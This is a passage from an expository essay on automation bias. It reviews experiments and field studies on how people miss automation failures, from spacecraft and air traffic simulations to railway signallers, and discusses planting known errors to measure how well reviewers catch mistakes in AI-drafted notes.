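The second spacecraft experiment tested what such people had taken in. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, the simulation stopped and Reichenbach and colleagues asked what the readings had been. Five students had checked everything and followed the aid anyway. Three of them said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, which would have fitted the aid's wrong diagnosis, but it had been much lower. A fourth could not recall how two of the readings compared. The fifth remembered all the contradictory evidence but could not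 clearly explain his decision. Of the 77 students who had rejected the diagnosis, all but four recalled everything they had checked.

The effort of checking is a weak justification for what these students did. Skipping a check saves effort at the risk of missing an error, but these students opened the readings without taking them in, so they made the effort and still ran the risk. A student who wasn't going to take in the readings would have done better not to open them. Suppose that inattention reduces a check's chance of catching an error from 80% to 10%. In the earlier example, checking would then be worthwhile only if more than 2% of outputs were wrong, instead of 0.25%.

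The timings in the first spacecraft experiment are evidence against the idea that students who had to check every diagnosis might click through the readings as a formality, to avoid the effort of thinking about them. While the aid was right, students who would later catch its error spent no longer on each reading than students who would follow it. Those who caught the error slowed down only when a reading contradicted the diagnosis. Careful checking therefore seems to have taken them little extra time until there was something to find, though it may have taken more concentration.

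The rarity of errors doesn't excuse these students either. The ideal observer in signal detection theory misses a larger share of errors when they are rare, but only because some wrong outputs look much like correct ones. The spacecraft's readings plainly contradicted the diagnosis, and the students had trained for hours to interpret them.

The recall test may not separate students who missed the low flow from those who noticed it and dismissed it, because the students answered after they had made their decision. A student who dismissed the low flow might later have remembered it as normal because that fitted the diagnosis. The timings make this less likely, since someone who noticed a contradiction would probably have paused over it. However, they come from the first experiment, and the recall test comes from the second.

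The drivers who crashed on the Swedish test track can't blame the cost of checking either, because they were already looking at the obstacle.

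## How far a single failure is from real work

A single-failure experiment removes the frequent errors that critics object to, but its participants have still used the tool for only about an hour and know they are in a study. Parasuraman and Manzey argued in their 2010 review that people probably monitor tools less well at work than in experiments, because errors are rarer at work and people detect a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer.

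### Extending the trend to rarer errors

Several experiments support the trend, including the one by May and colleagues, but only over the error rates that are practical to test. Beyond that range, the estimated miss rate depends heavily on how one extends the curve. In Wolfe's search experiment, people missed 16% of targets when 10% of the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% did. If every further tenfold drop in frequency adds another 14 percentage points, people would miss 58% of targets that appeared in one picture in 10,000. If each drop instead moves the miss rate the same distance along the bell curve used in signal detection theory, they would miss 66%.

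Misses could also level off, because people can't easily tell very low error rates apart. Someone who checks 100 outputs has about a 90% chance of seeing no errors from a tool that is wrong once in 1,000 cases, and a 99% chance with a tool that is wrong once in 10,000. Most people would have the same experience of both tools. If they checked one tool more closely than the other, it would have to be for another reason, such as what they had heard about it beforehand.

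### What people expect of the tool

Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, varied people's expectations without varying the automation's record. Participants controlled simulated air traffic either by hand or with automation that found and resolved conflicts between aircraft. The automation missed one conflict. The experimenters used instructions to lead participants to expect either constant or changing reliability, and timed the failure for when participants expected reliability to be either high or low.

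People caught the failure more often when they expected low reliability at that moment. The automation had not missed a conflict before then, so its record can't explain the difference. Experience also mattered, since trust rose over time until the failure.

The automation lowered people's workload and made them feel less engaged, but they did no better at the tasks it left to them. Moray's defence of them would require that they used the spare attention well elsewhere. There was little sign of this, though rest may have some value too.

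A detection rate from a single-failure experiment therefore depends partly on the instructions. Participants in the gauge experiment knew that the monitor was not completely reliable. A new employee who hears from colleagues that the system never fails would presumably check it less.

People at work can also anticipate some failures, because a tool's reliability often depends on conditions they can recognise. Suppose a car's steering assistance fails once every 100 kilometres in fog and once every 10,000 kilometres in clear weather, and 5% of driving is in fog. About 84% of the failures will happen in fog. A driver who knows this can be alert for most failures by watching closely for 5% of the distance. An experiment that places its one failure at an arbitrary moment gives people no such warning, so it may exaggerate how many failures an experienced driver would miss. It better represents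 the other 16%, which happen in clear weather, when the driver has no particular reason to expect a failure.

### Suspicion, stakes and backups

People who volunteer for a study often suspect that something will happen, so they perform better than they would in real work. For this reason, the researchers in the 1982 flight test let pilots think the test was about navigation. Suspicion may also partly explain why radiologists caught more cancers in a session they knew was a study than in normal screening.

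Working days are also longer than experimental sessions. But people who work by hand get tired too, as the students in the radar experiment did, so long hours may increase misses without increasing the number the tool causes.

Higher stakes and better training should reduce misses. A nuclear operator has far more to lose from a missed fault than a student does, and has learned over a long time what faults look like. But tool errors also misled the qualified controllers and pilots in earlier experiments, so neither fully protects people.

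Colleagues can catch what one person misses. If an operator misses half of all failures, and a colleague who checks independently also misses half, only a quarter get past both. But if the colleague looks only when the operator raises a concern, half still get through. A colleague who assumes the operator has already checked relies on the operator much as the operator relies on the tool.

A second automatic system can create the same problem. An experiment published in 2025 tested 192 people in simulated air traffic control with two kinds of automation. One highlighted pairs of aircraft that were in conflict or close to it, and the other resolved conflicts by itself. People had one or both, and the automation failed once. The table compares the other groups with the people who had only the resolver.

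| Automation | What failed | Share of people who missed the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Resolver | Resolver | comparison group |
| Highlighting and resolver | Resolver | 8 points lower |
| Highlighting and resolver | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

When the highlighting still worked, it also helped people detect the resolver's failure about 24 seconds sooner. When the highlighting failed, people seem to have taken the lack of a highlight to mean there was no conflict.

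If the four groups were equal in size, the margin of error for each difference could be up to 20 points either way. The 42-point difference is well outside this, but the other two are less certain. At face value, they imply that adding the highlighting reduces misses only if it fails in fewer than about 35% of the cases where the resolver fails (8 / (8 + 15)). Two systems that use the same radar data could easily fail together more often than that.

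### Professionals and the degree of automation

Researchers disagree about whether professionals handle automation failures worse when the automation does more of their job. A tool has a higher degree of automation if it takes over later stages of a task, such as choosing an action instead of only analysing information, or leaves the person less say at a given stage. The "lumberjack effect" is the idea that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the tool works but worsens it when the tool fails. The name comes from the saying that taller trees fall harder.

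In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues cite their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments as evidence for the lumberjack effect. For each experiment, they ranked the degrees of automation and the performance at each, counting differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if performance always improves with more automation and −1 if it always gets worse. The average was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation failed and people had to take over.

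The trade-off was sharper in experiments that compared tools for analysing information with tools for choosing an action, where the averages were 0.68 and −0.90. But the −0.90 seems to come from only two experiments, both from the laboratory that ran the spacecraft experiments.

Greg Jamieson, who had helped repeat the gauge experiment, and his colleague Gyrd Skraaning doubted in 2018 that these results applied to complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. They found little sign of the trade-off in those four.

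However, only one of the four, Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment with air traffic controllers, had a score for taking over after a breakdown. The score was zero, which means the differences were not significant. Yet those controllers detected one particular conflict better by hand than with an inaccurate aid, so the score presumably came from a different comparison. Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment with pilots was also among the four, but the meta-analysis included only the pilots' routine performance. Wrong information hurt their performance more when the display told them what to do, as the lumberjack effect predicts. The evidence on professionals is therefore limited, but some of it is consistent with the effect.

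Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews followed procedures either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. While they were testing the pressure relief system, a valve stuck open. Crews with more automation handled the failure no worse and had better situation awareness, meaning they better understood what was happening in the plant.

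Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment did not test the lumberjack effect, because it was the valve that failed, not the support system. A working system that helps crews manage faults might well improve how they handle a stuck valve. This is their strongest objection, and it matters for automation bias too, because the crews received no wrong advice and the experiment can't show whether they would have followed any. In defence of the test, the stuck valve did stop the support system from moving to the next step, so crews lost some of its help.

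The measure of situation awareness is also open to dispute. After each scenario, crews rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They also note that crews reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased. Crews may have said this because the new system was unfamiliar, but their reports are at least consistent with the lumberjack effect.

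Wickens and colleagues also suspect that eight crews per condition were too few. With eight crews, a comparison between two conditions has a four-in-five chance of reaching significance only if the average difference is at least about 1.2 times the typical variation in that difference across crews. Jamieson and Skraaning later added data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time or task performance (*p* = .78 and .70). The larger analysis makes it less likely that this kind of automation has a big effect on how crews handle this kind of fault, but the objection that the support system never gave wrong advice still applies.

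### Which failures experimenters choose

Skraaning and Jamieson took up the question of what counts as a failure in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They argue that definitions which are too narrow or too broad limit what models of human performance can explain, and they use three aviation events to show what a narrow definition leaves out. Their taxonomy has three main categories:

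- An elementary failure is the loss of a single function, often with no visible reason, as when the gauge monitor did not detect a fault.
- A systemic failure arises from the way parts of a system work together. In 2009, a faulty altimeter on a Turkish Airlines flight led the automatic throttle to cut the power as if the aircraft were landing.
- An interaction breakdown comes from a design that people can't follow, such as a change of mode that the display does not make clear.

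They suspected that experimenters almost always use elementary failures. A review of driving research later tested this by sorting 93 failures from experiments into the taxonomy. It attributed 82 to interaction breakdowns, mostly cases where the car entered an unexpected or hidden mode. Only two studies used systemic failures. So experimenters do use a narrow range of failures, but the range differs between fields.

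This narrowness could bias a single-failure experiment in either direction. In Skitka's experiment, the map and gauges were always accurate, so anyone who checked them could discover the aid's mistake. In real work, a faulty sensor may feed the same wrong reading to the tool and to the display used to check it. If half of the errors come from such sensors, a check that catches 80% of errors when the display is accurate, and none when it is wrong, will catch only 40% overall. But experienced people can often learn to recognise the causes of systemic failures, while an elementary failure in an experiment usually comes without warning.

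Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, questions whether "automation failure" is the right name for problems that involve a whole organisation. Hospital monitors that each work as intended can together produce so many alarms that staff stop responding. Investigators who call this a failure of automation may examine the devices and overlook the hospital that combined them. Similarly, when staff don't understand a system, they may need better training, or its display may be hard to learn.

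Chiou would therefore let one event have several labels, and thinks the taxonomy could be useful as a list of hazards to look for when testing a system. A more important objection for experimenters is that the taxonomy classifies failures by how they arise, and doesn't predict whether people will miss one kind more often than another. Someone would have to compare the kinds in the same task to find out.

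### Watching people at work

Researchers who observe people doing their normal jobs don't have to choose a failure. A study published in 2018 observed 21 British railway signallers, all with at least five years' experience of a system that sets routes for trains automatically. They monitor the system and can step in if they disagree with its choices. A researcher sat with them for 24 periods of 90 minutes and recorded what they were doing every five seconds.

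On average, the signallers spent 48% of the time only watching the screens, 9% intervening and 22% on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or making tea. Time spent watching ranged from 16% to 73%, and signallers at the same workstation often differed widely even though they handled nearly the same trains. No one at a desk went longer than four minutes and 35 seconds without doing some signalling work, and every absence from the desk lasted less than three minutes.

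These gaps show why the duration of a failure matters. If a wrong route had stayed on the screen for five minutes, every signaller would have been working for part of that time. A ten-second fault, as in the gauge experiment, could easily have started and ended during a conversation. But the researcher did not test whether signallers noticed the system's errors, so the study doesn't provide a miss rate. The signallers also knew that someone was watching them.

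It was not rare for people to see the system fail. The signallers agreed that it performed well in normal running, but strongly disagreed that it performed well during disruption. They seem to have known when to expect trouble, like the driver in the fog example.

Signallers who intervened less reported more trust in the system and a better understanding of it. The researchers suggest that understanding may matter more at work than reliability, which dominates laboratory studies of trust. This result is tentative because they made 57 comparisons among 19 people, using 19 statements for each of three activities. Nine comparisons were significant at the 5% level, when about three would be expected by chance.

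Research on driver assistance has produced less consistent results. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that in some earlier studies, drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on. It also reports that some studies found the automation made drivers' mental workload less suitable for the task, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Like the signallers' viewing times, glances show where people direct their attention, but not how many failures they miss.

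The errors that people miss when they review AI output are even harder to count. When a doctor overlooks an error in a drafted note, there is no correction to show that the error was there. Even if the physicians in the two-month scribe pilot had rated every note, their ratings could not have revealed the errors they had overlooked. Someone else would have had to compare the notes with recordings of the consultations.

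### Planted errors

An employer can get around this by planting errors whose positions it knows. Airport security software has long inserted pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real passengers' bags, and it then notifies the screener that the weapon was a test. Evans and her colleagues similarly added mammograms with cancer to a hospital's normal work. The planted items in both cases were targets rather than tool errors, but an employer could also put false statements into a scribe's drafts, as long as someone removed any that the doctors missed.

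Planting errors makes it much quicker to measure what share of errors reviewers catch. If they catch about 70%, an employer needs around 81 independent results to estimate that share to within ten percentage points. With one error planted in every 100 outputs, reviewers would see 81 planted errors in 8,100 outputs. If the tool's own errors occurred once in 10,000 outputs, reviewers would have to check about 810,000 outputs, and someone would still have to find the errors they missed.

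But planting also changes the error rate that people experience. If an employer plants errors in a share *s* of outputs, and the tool is wrong in a share *e* of the rest, then

experienced error rate = *s* + (1 − *s*)*e*.

If a tool errs once in 10,000 outputs and one in every 100 outputs contains a planted error, reviewers encounter errors in 1.01% of outputs. That is about 100 times the tool's own error rate, and about 99% of the errors are planted.

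Suppose that reviewers miss errors as often as Wolfe's participants missed targets, and that the trend continues in one of the two ways described earlier. They would catch 70% of errors while their employer was planting some, but only 34–42% at other times. A one-month test would therefore overstate how many errors they catch in other months. If the employer planted errors permanently, reviewers would keep catching 70% of real errors, so the planting would reduce misses as well as measure them.

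That benefit depends on people responding to planted and real errors in the same way. Screeners who learn each time that the weapon was a test may come to treat every weapon as a test. They also get feedback that real work rarely provides, since nobody can tell a screener about a real weapon that everyone missed.

Planted errors must also resemble the tool's real ones. Suppose doctors catch 80% of false statements in drafted notes and 40% of omissions, and the two are equally common. They catch 60% of errors overall, but a test that plants only false statements would give a figure of 80%. An employer can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of, so the method is least informative about failures nobody anticipated.
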